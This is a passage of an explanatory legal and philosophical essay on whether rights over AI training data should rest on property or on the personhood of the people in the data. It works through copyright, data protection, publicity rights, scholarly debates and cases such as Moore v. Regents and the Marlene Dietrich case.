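# Property or personhood as the basis for rights over AI training data

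## What AI training takes from people, and the two kinds of right that could answer it

Generative AI models produce text, images, sound and video. Companies train them by running very large collections of existing material through a model and adjusting the model until it can predict such material well. People made most of that material. Copyright mostly treats it as property that others need the owner's permission to use. Data protection, privacy and likeness law mostly protect the person the material is about, who keeps some say over it no matter who owns the file. Arguments for this second kind of protection appeal to personhood, which here means the personhood of the people in the data, not legal personhood for AI systems.

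An invented example helps distinguish the two kinds of right. A woman who narrates audiobooks for a living has published a novel and recorded the audiobook herself. Some years ago she wrote about an illness on a public blog, and she now asks an AI assistant about her contracts and sometimes her symptoms. The novel, recordings, blog posts and chats can all end up in training data, and no single right suits all of them equally well.

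### How material passes through training

Developers must first collect training data, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes the main routes. Developers run automated tools that copy, or "scrape", web pages, or they download existing collections such as Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion pages. Some have used pirate libraries. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books, came from an unauthorised file-sharing source. Developers also license material from publishers and use what their own customers type. OpenAI, for instance, trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. The narrator's novel could therefore enter a training set through a pirate library, her blog through Common Crawl, and her chats through the company that runs the assistant.

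She would probably not hear about any of it, and the developer may not know either. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft from the board of European data protection authorities, distinguish targeted scraping, which follows set criteria, from untargeted scraping, in which the software follows every link it finds. The developer knows less about whose data it has collected as the crawl gets wider.

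Developers then curate the data. They filter out duplicates and low-quality items; the makers of LAION-5B, an image dataset, threw out about 90% of some 50 billion candidate image-caption pairs. Developers also clean what is left, removing menu buttons, "like" counters and sometimes the author's name and copyright notice. Then they merge collections, and may repeat the sources they value most. Each step can make a copy in the ordinary sense, such as a file of a novel that someone could open and read.

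The finished dataset is then copied to fast storage, and copied again in small batches into the computer's memory. The copies in memory exist only briefly, and US law counts a copy only if it lasts for more than a transitory period. A US appeals court once found that 1.2 seconds in a buffer was too short. This matters little in practice, because the earlier copies clearly count. Deleting the dataset afterwards does not undo those copies in law, and the major developers often keep their datasets for future projects.

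The adjustment of the model is a different kind of step. Software first converts text into tokens, which are numbers that stand for words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model itself is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, which start out random. Given a run of tokens, it returns a probability for every token that might come next. Suppose the novel contains the sentence "The harbour lights went out one by one." Training feeds in "The harbour lights", checks how much probability the model gave to "went", and shifts the weights slightly so that "went" becomes likelier after those words. It does the same for each later word, and then for the rest of the dataset. In symbols, training lowers the sum of

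−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

over the tokens xₜ in the data. Each term is zero when the model gives the true next token a probability of 1, and grows as that probability falls. Models for images, video and audio follow the same general principles, though many image models learn to remove random noise from a picture instead of predicting the next token.

After this step, the novel usually survives only as a statistical trace, a great many tiny adjustments mixed in with those from everybody else's writing. The advocacy group Public Knowledge told the Copyright Office that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion take up about 4 gigabytes, while the images it was trained on take up around 80,000. The exception is memorisation, where a model stores training material in a way that lets it reproduce the material closely. In those cases, the Office sees a strong argument that copying the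 weights also copies the work.

The traces that training data leaves in a model spread further than the dataset itself. Meta published the weights of its Llama 3 models, and Perplexity and Nvidia trained them further to make their own products. One version had over six million downloads in a month. A right that covers only the dataset on Meta's servers would not apply to the downloaded copies or the products built from them.

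The last step is output. A user types a request, and the model repeatedly picks a likely next token until it has an answer. The answer might contain a passage close to one in the novel or, from an audio model, speech that sounds like the narrator. It might also contain inferred information about her that she may never have supplied. The EDPB counts this among the risks of scraping, because a model could combine training data about one person with data about others. This stage can also create new copies, because many systems search the web while they answer and copy the full text of pages into the model's input, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. A system can copy the narrator's blog post this way even if no developer trained a model on it.

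### Property rights and personality rights

A property right is a right over a thing, enforceable against everyone, which its holder can normally license, sell and leave to heirs. A personality right protects a person's dignity, identity or private life, and the person normally cannot give it up entirely or separate it from herself. Most of the laws that bear on AI training resemble one kind of right more than the other but don't fit it perfectly.

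Copyright is the closest to pure property. It gives the owner of an original work the exclusive right to reproduce, distribute, perform, display and adapt it. It covers the novel and the wording of the blog posts, but not the fact that the narrator was ill. The owner doesn't have to be the author. The narrator may have assigned the copyright in the novel to her publisher, and the producer of an audiobook often owns the recording.

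Copyright law also includes moral rights, which are based on personality. They entitle an author to have her name on the work and to object to distortions of it. Under the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, she keeps these rights even after selling the economic ones, though countries differ on whether she can waive them.

Data protection law is closer to the personhood approach. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. This includes the blog, the chats and any recording in which the narrator is recognisable. She can ask for access, correction or erasure, or object to the use, whether or not she owns anything. The GDPR prohibits developers from using health data unless a specific exception applies. These rights do not amount to ownership. According to a 2026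 overview in Quartz, no jurisdiction gives people property rights in their personal data, and the EDPB has rejected the idea that such data are a "tradeable commodity".

The right of publicity, the US right to control commercial use of one's name, face or voice, is harder to classify as a property right or a personhood right. It protects something personal, but many states treat it as transferable, much like a copyright.

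Several of these rights can apply to one file. In *Co-generation of data*, a report for the Global Partnership on AI, Strowel and Schwamberger (2024) decline to sort training material into "data" and "content" because, they argue, the two words describe the same material at different levels. "Data" refers to the zeros and ones, and "content" refers to what they mean. The narrator's audiobook recording, for example, is a copyright work, personal data and a sample of her voice, and three different people might hold the rights to it.

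### Three ways to protect an entitlement

The ground of a right is the reason somebody has it, and how the law protects it is a separate decision. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) supplied the vocabulary that lawyers still use to distinguish the two.

They begin with the entitlement itself. When interests conflict, the state has to choose a side, for example between a neighbour who wants to make noise and one who wants silence. In training, the choice lies between the developer's entitlement to use the novel and the author's entitlement to refuse. Fair use, the US copyright defence that permits some copying without a licence, gives the entitlement to the developer wherever it applies, and the author then has nothing to sell. If the author does hold the entitlement, the law can protect it in any of three ways:

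- Under a property rule, a developer that wants the entitlement must buy it from her at a price she accepts. She can turn down every offer.
- Under a liability rule, the developer may go ahead without asking, provided it pays a value that a court or other public body has set. That she would have held out for more makes no difference.
- Under a rule of inalienability, she may not sell, even to a willing buyer at a price she likes.

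A property *rule* is a form of protection, and despite its name it can protect a personality right as easily as a property right. Most entitlements are protected by more than one kind of rule. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, a private buyer must meet a homeowner's price, the government can take the house and pay its assessed value, and an owner who is drunk or incompetent cannot sell.

They also point out that where bargaining is very expensive, an entitlement tends to stay with whoever first receives it, nearly as if the law had banned its sale. This matters for training, which can involve millions or billions of works. If developers hold the entitlement, the narrator can hardly buy it back from each of them, and if authors hold it, a small developer may never get all the agreements it needs.

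### Why the ground does not settle the protection

Voice and likeness law provides the clearest evidence. Tennessee's 2024 ELVIS Act rewrote the state's right of publicity to add voices and address AI replicas. The Right of Publicity Roadmap, a guide to US state laws, describes this as a property right that is "freely assignable and licensable". According to the statutory text in Counsel Stack's *Property right in use of name, photograph, likeness*, the right also outlives the person. So in Tennessee, the narrator could sell the rights in her voice outright.

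The NO FAKES Act of 2026, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would create a federal right over digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made imitations of an identifiable person's face, body or voice. The bill describes this as "a property right" but makes it "not assignable during the life of the individual", so the narrator could license her voice but could not sell the right itself. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced the bill in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The Copyright Office had proposed a similar mixture two years earlier. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Recommends Unassignable Federal Right to Digital Replicas* (2024) described the proposal as a new form of property right that nobody could assign, with licences of ten years at most.

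China's legislature started from the opposite basis but reached a result fairly close to the American bill. Book Four of the National People's Congress' *Civil Code of the People's Republic of China* (2020) treats likeness as a personality right, applies the same rules to the voice, and bars anyone from waiving, transferring or inheriting such rights. A person may still authorise others to use her likeness and charge for it, but she also has a right to end the contract. If the contract has no clear term, either side can end it at any time with reasonable notice. She can end a contract with a clear term for just cause, but must compensate the other side for its loss unless the reason was beyond her responsibility.

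Copyright does not always give its owner a veto. US law has long let musicians record their own version of a released song without the songwriter's consent if they pay a royalty set under statute, which is a liability rule on top of a property right. The U.S. Copyright Office also considered compulsory licences for AI training. Data protection, though framed as a fundamental right, can leave a person with neither a veto nor payment. Private companies that scrape for training often rely on legitimate interest, a GDPR basis for using personal data without consent. The developer must show that the use is necessary and that the person's interests do not outweigh its own, but it does not have to pay her.

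So the label on a right is a poor guide to what the right does for its holder.

### Four tests for better protection

One right could be "better" than another in several senses. Calabresi and Melamed weighed economic efficiency and the distribution of wealth alongside justice, and a right that protects the narrator well might still burden everyone else too much. Four tests help to answer the narrower question of how well a right protects the person whose material goes into training.

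1. Whom does the right cover? Copyright helps the narrator with her novel if she still owns it. It does nothing for a friend whose own illness she mentioned on the blog, whereas data protection can cover them both.

2. Can she sign it away? A ban on sale may not be enough. In the Right of Publicity Roadmap's *NO FAKES Act Introduced in Senate*, the law professor Jennifer Rothman welcomed the ban on assignment in the 2024 version of the bill but objected that broad licences, which could run for ten years, might still cost people control of their own voices. A narrator who needs the next job may sign whatever the contract contains.

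3. What does it reach? It may reach the copy in the dataset, the trained model, the output or the inference, and a right against copying can lose its hold once only a trace remains. Personality rights have gaps of their own. The GDPR right to take one's data elsewhere, as Quartz points out, covers what a person has provided and leaves out what a company has inferred.

4. What remedy follows? A court or regulator might order payment, deletion of the dataset, changes to the model or an end to certain outputs. Payment could make good a lost licence fee for the novel, but it would not make the illness private again. Deleting the dataset would achieve little if the developer had already published the weights.

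## The argument for owning one's data, and the objections to it

Lawyers, economists and technologists have argued since the 1960s that people should own their personal data, though no country recognizes such ownership. Some say ownership would be fair because people made the data. Others say it would be useful because a company would have to ask people before using their data.

### Ownership earned by work

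The fairness argument goes back to the English philosopher John Locke. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), Locke asked how anyone could come to own part of a world that belonged to everybody in common. He reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Each person owns herself.
2. She therefore owns her labour.
3. By working on something that nobody owns, she mixes her labour with it.
4. Anyone who then takes the thing takes her labour too, so the thing is hers, provided she has left enough, and as good, for others.

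Locke's argument suits the narrator's novel well, because she made it from words that nobody owns and that everyone else can still use. The argument does not suit the fact of her illness, which she did not produce by working. Her medical file did take work, but doctors and clerks did most of it, so by Locke's reasoning the file would seem to belong to the hospital.

Locke's reasoning doesn't give a novelist much of a claim over a model trained on her novel. The American philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), asked whether someone who empties a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or just wastes the juice. Her novel is likewise a tiny part of the training set. The developer has also worked on the data, by filtering, cleaning and merging them, and so may have the better claim under Locke's reasoning.

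A legal proposal that appeared in China in March 2026 would create a new property right in training data and give it to the developer that trains a model on them. The developer could hold, use, profit from and dispose of the data, as long as they were legitimate and original. The proposal starts from the view that China's basic rules for data, put forward in December 2022, do not fit the way developers build large language models. Those rules rest on property rights and cover the circulation of data, the sharing of revenue, and security. The justification for the new right is partly Locke's, since ownership would recognise the developer's labour, and partly economic, since it would encourage developers to look after training data, which are in short supply.

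Such a right would have to coexist with personality rights, so the narrator might still be able to object to the use of her blog. But the company would own the collection, so creating property rights in data does not by itself help the people the data describe.

Supporters of "data as labour" start from the same premise but claim pay rather than ownership. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier made the case in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), and the law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl developed it in *Radical Markets* (2018). They argue that AI systems depend on material that people supply, and that supplying it is work even when it feels like leisure. In their view, companies pay nothing for it because most people do not realise they are working, and because each person faces a few very large buyers alone. If companies paid, people would share in the gains from AI and would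 have a reason to supply better data. Posner and Weyl therefore want something like trade unions for data, which could bargain for many people at once and call strikes.

A claim to be paid doesn't depend on who owns the model, just as a car worker can demand wages without owning the car. But it protects people only as workers. The narrator mentioned a friend's illness on the blog, and that friend did no work and may want the information removed from the training set.

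### Making companies ask first

The American privacy scholar Alan Westin proposed ownership for a different reason in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967). The copyright scholar Litman (2000) quotes the central passage in *Information Privacy/Information Property*. Westin thought of personal information as "the right of decision over one's private personality" and wanted the law to define it as property, so that it would have the safeguards against government and business that property already had. Under his proposal, anyone else who circulated the information would also owe special duties for handling a "dangerous commodity", much as a company that transports explosives does.

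Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, gave the argument its best-known form in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). In Calabresi and Melamed's vocabulary, he wanted a property rule for personal data, so that a company would have to reach an agreement with a person before taking their data, rather than take it and leave the person to prove harm later. Negotiating with every website would be tedious, so Lessig hoped that software would do it. He pointed to the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a proposed standard that would let a browser compare a site's privacy practices with the user's preferences.

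In *Privacy As Intellectual Property?*, the law professor Samuelson (2000) explained why giving people ownership of their data might reduce its collection. A company that uses personal data gets all the profit, while other people bear much of the harm, so it collects too much. If it had to buy the data, it might collect less. Each person could also choose which data to sell. The narrator, for example, might sell her recordings but keep her chats private.

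A market of this kind would need an elaborate system to run it. Samuelson describes a plan by Kenneth Laudon, an early supporter of data markets, in which people would deposit their information in local "information banks". The banks would sell it in pooled baskets on a national exchange and pass the proceeds back, minus a fee. They would notify people whenever they sold a basket containing their names. Using personal information without permission would be a crime.

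### Signing the rights away

Samuelson nevertheless opposed ownership, mainly because a buyer can normally resell property to anyone. This works well for cars but badly for personal data. The narrator might let an audiobook app analyse her recordings to improve its search results, and she could probably put a price on that use, but not on every later use by every company that might buy the recordings from the app. To protect her, the law would have to forbid resale without her permission, which is the reverse of the usual rule for property.

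Litman thinks the problem is more fundamental, because in her view the whole point of making something property is to make it easier to transfer. One of her examples is the General Allotment Act of 1887. Settlers and miners wanted land on Native American reservations, so Congress divided the reservations into parcels and made individual Native Americans the eventual owners. Within 48 years, 90 million acres had passed to other owners.

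She expects much the same to happen with data. A supermarket would offer a discount card, a website would show an "I accept" box, and customers would hand over their rights without reading the terms. The company would then have a stronger legal claim to the data than it has today, and more reason to collect them.

Litman does not expect software to help either. Banks could already let customers tick a box to refuse any reuse of their data, but they don't, because honouring the refusal would cost them money. With negotiating software, the customer would only learn sooner that she cannot have a credit card on those terms. P3P's later history fits her prediction. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, adopted it in 2002 and retired it in 2018 after it had found little use. But this did not fully test Lessig's idea, because users had no property right to back up their preferences.

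Owning their data could even leave people with less protection than they have now. The privacy scholar Solove points out in *Privacy as Property?* that when privacy laws let a person delete her data or withdraw her consent, companies cannot make her bargain those rights away. If she could sell the data, a company might insist that she give up the rights as well. Solove also doubts that people could set a sensible price, because they reveal information in small pieces that each look harmless, and the danger comes when a company combines them. The narrator's blog and chats, for example, may reveal much more together than either does alone.

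Some critics would object even if people were paid a fair price for their data. In *Examined Lives*, Cohen (2000) argues that the usual debates about data privacy treat people as the objects of other people's choices and trades, despite their talk of liberty. People need some freedom from monitoring, scrutiny and categorisation to develop autonomy, and someone who sells her data gives up some of that freedom. Samuelson reports a similar view that, if privacy is a civil liberty, a market in personal data may make no more sense than a market in votes. The property theorist Margaret Radin had already argued that some things are too closely tied to a person to be for sale.

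The "I accept" box is as much of a problem for laws based on consent as for those based on property, but a person can often withdraw consent later and usually cannot undo a sale.

### Deciding who owns what

Even if nobody ever signed anything away, the law would have to decide who owned the data to begin with, which is harder than deciding who owns land or oil. Kamp notes in *From property to power* that data are non-rivalrous, so one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Several people often create data together, and anyone can copy them without limit.

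The fact that data can be copied without anyone losing it does not rule out property, since this is also true of novels, which copyright covers. But it does remove the usual reasons for property. Samuelson observes that property normally helps allocate scarce resources, and that here privacy is scarce and data is not. Copyright also gives people a reason to write books, whereas most facts about people's health and shopping would exist without that incentive.

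Purtova (2013), in *Illusion of Personal Data as No One's Property*, replies that data are not as freely available as this suggests. Companies that harvest personal data through their platforms can shut out both individuals and competitors, which gives them a kind of ownership in practice. If so, refusing ownership to individuals leaves the data under the platforms' control rather than unowned. This argument is strong for the narrator's chats, which the assistant's provider can keep from everyone else, but weaker for her public blog, which any developer can scrape. It also does not show that legal ownership would give her control, because she might sign that ownership straight back to the platform.

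The objection that data can be jointly created is harder to answer. In Solove's example, Jack sells Jill a copy of *War and Peace*. The sale is a fact about both of them, and either could claim it. Genetic data raise the same problem within families. Requiring everyone involved to agree to every use would let one person block the rest, while requiring only one person's agreement would let someone sell information about a friend's illness.

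A court may also decide that the company created the data's value. When American Express cardholders sued over the sale of their names, an Illinois appeals court held in 1995 that a single name had "little or no intrinsic value" to the company, which created value by sorting and combining the names. Solove thinks the court looked for lost money and so missed the real harm, which was that the cardholders could do nothing about how their data was used.

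Litman objects that owning facts would also restrict other people's speech, because the owner of a fact could limit what others did with it. This conflicts with much of US free speech law. If the narrator owned the fact of her illness, she might be able to stop a former friend from writing about it. Solove adds that even complete ownership would not protect her from predictions a company made about her using a model trained on other people's data.

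### Ownership with limits

Schwartz (2004), in *Property, Privacy, and Personal Data*, answers the critics by dropping the assumption that owners must be free to sell everything at once. He treats property as a bundle of separate powers that lawmakers can include or leave out. US copyright already works this way to some extent, since authors can end a transfer of their rights after a set number of years, even if they agreed otherwise.

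In Schwartz's model, the narrator could let one company use her data for one kind of purpose. Any unrelated use, or any transfer to an outside company, would need her separate agreement, and silence would count as refusal. These limits would bind every later holder of the data, whereas a contract binds only the people who made it. A tag attached to the data would show later holders what she had allowed. She could also leave the arrangement, which Schwartz calls a right of exit. Damages and enforcement bodies would back up these rules. Part of the model already exists in US law. Under the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988, a video shop needs a customer's permission each time it passes on the titles she has rented.

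This largely meets the objection about resale. Schwartz accepts that it does not make bargaining equal, because a customer who needs a bank account will probably agree to whatever the bank proposes. He relies on the right of exit to keep a bad bargain from lasting.

A property model in which limits on use travel with the data would be hard to apply to AI training. Developers could remove a permission tag when they clean the text, as they often do with names and copyright notices. After training, there may also be no separate item left to carry the limit.

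Whether Schwartz's model still counts as property is debatable. Pearce's *Personality, property and other provocations* counts the power to transfer a thing on one's own terms among the main marks of a property right, and Schwartz limits that power. His model's main addition to an ordinary contract is the power to enforce limits against third parties, which rights based on personality can also provide. Samuelson gives the example of a sculptor who uses moral rights to make a later owner remove ribbons from a sculpture's neck. She considered a similar right for personal data, but doubted that it would be readily accepted in US law.

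Ownership would still have a practical advantage: a blogger who owned her data would not have to show that its use had made her lose a job or caused her distress. The legal scholar Bambauer explains that under a property approach, losing control of data is a harm in itself, while an approach based on torts, which are civil wrongs such as negligence, manages the risks of an activity.

### A patient's cells

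*Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990), decided by the Supreme Court of California, is a leading case on the choice between property and consent, although it concerned human cells and not data. John Moore had leukaemia, and in 1976 his doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, David Golde, recommended removing his spleen. According to Moore, Golde had already arranged to use parts of the spleen for research without telling him. For nearly seven years Moore kept travelling from Seattle to give blood, bone marrow and other samples, because Golde told him his health required it.

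Meanwhile, Golde developed Moore's cells into a cell line, a population of cells that keeps growing in the laboratory. The university patented it. A biotechnology company gave Golde rights to 75,000 shares and agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000 over three years. The court had to assume that Moore's account was true, because there had been no trial.

Moore sued for conversion, a tort that protects owners against the taking or misuse of their property. He also sued because Golde had obtained his consent without mentioning the research or the money. The court rejected the conversion claim but allowed the consent claim against Golde to go ahead.

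The majority found no earlier case in which a patient still owned cells after their removal, and state law tightly restricted what anyone could do with such tissue. It also held that the patented cell line was factually and legally distinct from the cells in Moore's body. Policy mattered at least as much, because conversion makes a defendant liable even if it knew of no wrongdoing. Moore could therefore have sued any researcher who received a sample, and laboratories routinely shared samples. The majority also thought that property law was a poor fit for a patient's privacy and dignity, and that the doctor's duty to inform his patient protected those interests directly.

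Litman uses Moore's case to argue that tort law can protect people without making them owners. She stresses that his claim survived even though he had signed a form with the standard wording about medical research.

Justice Mosk, who dissented, thought the consent claim was of little use. To win, Moore would have to prove that he would have refused the operation if he had known everything, and that any sensible patient would have too. Hardly anyone with leukaemia would turn down an operation that might save his life because the doctor also planned some research. The right to consent also let a patient refuse, but did not let him agree in return for a share of the profits. And the claim applied directly only to the doctor, although the companies might have gained more.

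Justice Broussard, who agreed with the majority only in part, was more hopeful about the consent claim, since Moore might well have refused the later visits. But he found the property ruling odd because it implied that the cells could be someone else's property but not Moore's. If another company had stolen them from the university's laboratory, he wrote, the university could obviously have sued it for conversion.

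Much of this applies to AI training. A developer can describe its model, like the cell line, as a new product distinct from the raw material. A strict property right could also make a small company liable for adapting a published model without knowing what data it was trained on. But an author who relied on consent would face the problem Mosk identified of having to prove that disclosure would have changed anything.

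The main difference is that Golde, as Moore's doctor, owed him duties. The company that runs the narrator's assistant deals with her directly and could tell her what it plans to do with her chats. A developer that scrapes her blog has never dealt with her, so a duty that depended on such a relationship would not protect the blog. A property right would protect it, and so would a personality right enforceable against strangers.

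## The argument from personhood, and the objections to it

The idea of a personality right enforceable against strangers is much older than data protection. Its early supporters adopted it because property seemed to explain some familiar wrongs badly, beginning with the piracy of books.

### From books to private life

In *Of the Injustice of Counterfeiting Books* (1785), the philosopher Kant tried to explain why nobody should reprint a book without permission. He did not think property could explain it, because people who buy copies own them and can normally do what they like with them, and few buyers would sign a contract that stopped them.

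Kant argued that a book is a speech in which the author addresses the public and the publisher only delivers the words. A pirate printer therefore carries on the author's business in the author's name and against his wishes, so the printer must hand over the profits and pay for any loss. The author always keeps the right to speak for himself, even if the publisher transfers the right to print.

Kant's reasoning protects less than modern copyright does. He thought anyone could copy a drawing or a sculpture, because he classed these as things rather than acts. He also allowed translations, and reworked versions published under the reviser's own name, because neither was the author's own speech. He would presumably have allowed a model to be trained on the narrator's novel and used to write new stories. Using a clone of the narrator's voice to address the public as if the narrator were speaking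 would be a much clearer wrong.

Warren and Brandeis (1890), in *The Right to Privacy*, applied a similar idea to private life. They were worried about newspaper gossip and new cameras that could take a picture without the subject's knowledge. Courts already stopped people from publishing others' private letters, usually on the ground that the letters were property. Warren and Brandeis thought this explanation failed. If a man wrote in his diary that he did not dine with his wife, copyright would cover his sentence, but the courts would also stop a stranger from publishing the fact. An English court had barred a catalogue that only described etchings Queen Victoria and Prince Albert had made for their own pleasure.

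They also rejected labour, the basis of Locke's argument, as the test of what the courts protected, because behaving well at home can take more effort than writing a book. Contract did not explain the protection either, because someone whose picture is taken secretly has no agreement with the photographer. They concluded that the courts were really protecting an "inviolate personality", and that the right held against everyone.

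Such a right could bind a developer that had never dealt with the narrator. But Warren and Brandeis thought it ended once a person published the facts herself. The narrator wrote about her illness on a public blog, so she would have no claim, although the friend whose illness she mentioned might still have one. They were also concerned with publication, and training a model on a text does not necessarily publish it.

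### Informational self-determination

German law later developed a right that covers more than publication. The German Civil Code allows a person to claim damages for injury to life, body, health, freedom, property or a similar right. Plaintiffs had long argued that personality was a similar right, but according to the case materials in *Princess Soraya* (1973), the courts essentially rejected this until after the Second World War. In 1954 the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), West Germany's highest civil court, recognised a general right of personality, relying on the new constitution's protection of human dignity and the free development of personality. In that case, a newspaper had printed a lawyer's formal demand for a correction as if it were an ordinary reader's letter. The wrong, as in Kant's argument, was presenting someone's words to the public on terms he had not chosen.

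The Federal Constitutional Court extended this right to data after a dispute over a census. A 1982 law required people to state their religious affiliation, job, housing and journey to work, among other things, and let officials use some of the answers to correct local population registers. The court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) upheld the questions, subject to extra safeguards. It struck down the use of answers to correct the registers and most of the rules that let statistical offices pass individual answers to other authorities.

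The judges worried mainly that computers could store the answers indefinitely, find them in seconds and combine them with other records into a nearly complete profile. People who cannot tell what others know about them may try not to stand out, for instance by staying away from a protest they expect the authorities to record. The judges thought this would harm democracy as well as the individual. They therefore recognised a right to "informational self-determination", under which each person decides, in principle, who may learn and use her personal data. They added that no data could be assumed insignificant any more, since a trivial detail may become revealing when combined with others.

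The judges did not make people the owners of their data, reasoning that personal information reflects a person's dealings with others and so cannot belong to her alone. The state may restrict the right for an overriding public interest through a clear and proportionate law.

The judges also recognised that nobody could list every future use of a census, although the state normally had to specify in advance what it would do with people's data. They accepted open-ended use for statistics if officials kept the answers confidential, deleted names and other identifiers, and made the data anonymous as soon as possible. A developer cannot list every future use of a general-purpose model either, but it would struggle to meet those conditions, since a model can memorise names along with the surrounding text. The comparison is limited because the judgment concerned a state that forced people to answer,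 not a company that scraped what they had published.

The EU later made data protection a fundamental right separate from privacy. Its Charter of Fundamental Rights, proclaimed in 2000 and binding since 2009, protects private life in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8. Article 8 can therefore protect the narrator's blog even though she made it public. But it also allows a company to use personal data with consent or on another legitimate basis laid down by law, so it does not give her a veto.

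### What follows if the right protects a person

The general argument is that people shape their identities and relationships partly by choosing what others know about them. A writer may tell her doctor one thing, her readers another and her publisher nothing. If a stranger uses such information against her will, he takes that choice away from her, which wrongs her even if she loses no money.

The argument from personhood is strong when someone reveals a secret or builds a profile. It is weaker when a model learned a little about grammar from the narrator's blog and can't produce anything about her. Supporters could reply that she often can't know which has happened, and that uncertainty about what others know was one of the harms in the census judgment. This reply justifies giving her information about the training, but it doesn't show that every use of her blog wrongs her equally.

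If a right over training data protects the person, that person can permit particular uses of the data but cannot give up the right altogether. In the *Marlene Dietrich Case* (1999), which concerned the film star's name and picture, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) held that nobody can completely and finally surrender such a right, because that would conflict with human dignity and self-determination. The privacy scholar Orla Lynskey, whose work Pearce discusses, makes a similar distinction for data protection. People can let a company use their data freely, but they cannot give up the right to data protection itself.

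On the traditional view, personality rights also end at death. The German jurist Otto von Gierke argued in 1895 that they could not be transferred or inherited. If so, the narrator's children could inherit any copyright she held in her novel, which would last for decades, but they could not object to a company's use of her blog.

### Free speech, vagueness and weak remedies

Litman's objection that owning facts would restrict speech applies to personality rights too. Biographers and journalists often have to write about people who object, and Warren and Brandeis would not have accepted truth as a defence, though they did exempt matters of public interest. The Federal Constitutional Court likewise let statistical offices pass on census data without names and addresses for scientific purposes.

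Courts can protect speech by weighing the interests in each case. According to Mondaq's *the use of images or names of public figures in advertising*, a music producer and a prince complained to the European Court of Human Rights about cigarette advertisements that used their first names to joke about their troubles. The court found that the German court had fairly balanced the tobacco company's free expression against the men's privacy, partly because the advertisements were humorous.

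The drawback of weighing is that people can't be sure of the result in advance. Warren and Brandeis admitted that no fixed formula would work. They thought it wrong to publish that a shy private citizen could not spell, but acceptable to say the same of a candidate for Congress. A developer could hardly make that judgment for each of billions of pages.

This makes the right hard to apply, but a fixed list of private facts would miss details that are revealing only in combination. Copyright is hard to apply for a similar reason, since fair use also depends on weighing several factors. But a right that the narrator can only test in court will not help her much unless a regulator takes up her case or she can afford a lawyer.

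She may not win much money either, because distress has no market price. In a 1958 case, a man found his picture on an advertising poster for a drug reputed to increase sexual potency. The trial court awarded him 1,000 marks, an appeal court raised this to 10,000, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld the higher sum. The court explained that without such payments, violations of dignity would often go unpunished and the protection would weaken. But German courts award money for such harm only when the intrusion is serious and no other remedy is satisfactory. The court's reasoning therefore supports an award to the man on the poster but gives much less help to millions of people who each suffer a small intrusion when a developer trains on their posts. They would have to rely on orders to stop the use or delete the data.

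### People who want to sell

Some people would rather have the money than the protection. If the law forbids the narrator to sell the rights in her voice, it overrides her judgment about her career, and she may lose a buyer who would have paid well.

Radin argues that some property is part of a person's identity. To a jeweller, any ring of the same value could replace a wedding ring, but to the person who wears it, no replacement would be the same. Radin calls the wearer's ring "personal property" and the jeweller's ring "fungible property", and she thinks the personal kind deserves stronger protection. On this view, a person's claim to own something can rest on personhood, so the property and personhood traditions are not strict alternatives.

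However, Radin also argues in *Reinterpreting Property* that some things, such as bodily integrity, are too personal to be property at all. In her 1987 article *Market-Inalienability*, she held that people may give certain things away but should not sell them, because putting a price on parts of a person encourages everyone to see people as collections of goods. She accepted that a ban could also hurt poor people who needed the money, and called this a double bind. She therefore allowed for partial markets, in which people can sell something under limits that protect its personal side. The NO FAKES bill fits this approach because it would let the narrator license her voice but not sell the right.

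Lawmakers would still have to decide what counts as too personal. Schnably objects in *Property and Pragmatism* that Radin relies on a social consensus that does not exist. Narrators may disagree about whether their voices are part of themselves or tools of the trade.

Other writers use personhood to argue for ownership. In *Who Owns My AI Twin?*, Jurcys, Greenwald and colleagues (2026) discuss AI systems built from one person's data to imitate her knowledge, personality and behaviour. They call these twins "intimate extensions of the individual" and conclude that the individual should own them. The narrator would then have a claim against a company that treated her twin as its own product. But owners can ordinarily sell what they own, and the twin's being so close to her is also a reason to stop her from selling it. The premise supports giving the narrator control over her twin, but it doesn't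 show that this control should be ownership.

### Personality rights with a commercial value

The US right of publicity got its name from the Second Circuit's *Haelan Laboratories, Inc. v. Topps Chewing Gum, Inc.* (1953), a federal appeals court decision in a dispute between two chewing gum makers. Baseball players had given Haelan the exclusive right to use their photographs to sell its gum. Topps knew about these contracts but still used pictures of some of the same players.

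Topps argued that the players had merely promised not to sue Haelan for invading their privacy. Under New York law the right of privacy was personal and no player could transfer it, Topps said, so Haelan had acquired nothing it could enforce against a rival. The majority held that, in addition to his right of privacy, a man has a right in the publicity value of his photograph, and that he can grant it exclusively to one company. They reasoned that many actors and ballplayers did not mind appearing in advertisements but would object strongly if they were no longer paid for it. They would usually earn nothing unless they could promise an advertiser that its competitors would not use the same pictures. The judges thought it immaterial whether this right was called "property".

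The decision shows that a right nobody can transfer may be worth little to someone who wants to earn money from it. But the players had granted their rights for a fixed term, with an option to extend. They did not need the power to sell their likenesses permanently, so *Haelan* is a better argument for exclusive licences than for outright sale.

In the Dietrich case, the German judges held that the personality right also protects commercial interests. Marlene Dietrich died in 1992, and a musical about her life opened in Berlin the following year. The production company let Fiat use her picture and first name for a special "Marlene" model of a Lancia, of which Fiat sold a hundred. The company also put her picture on mugs, T-shirts and telephone cards and, in return for make-up, printed a cosmetics advertisement with her likeness in the programme. Dietrich's daughter and sole heir sued the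 producer.

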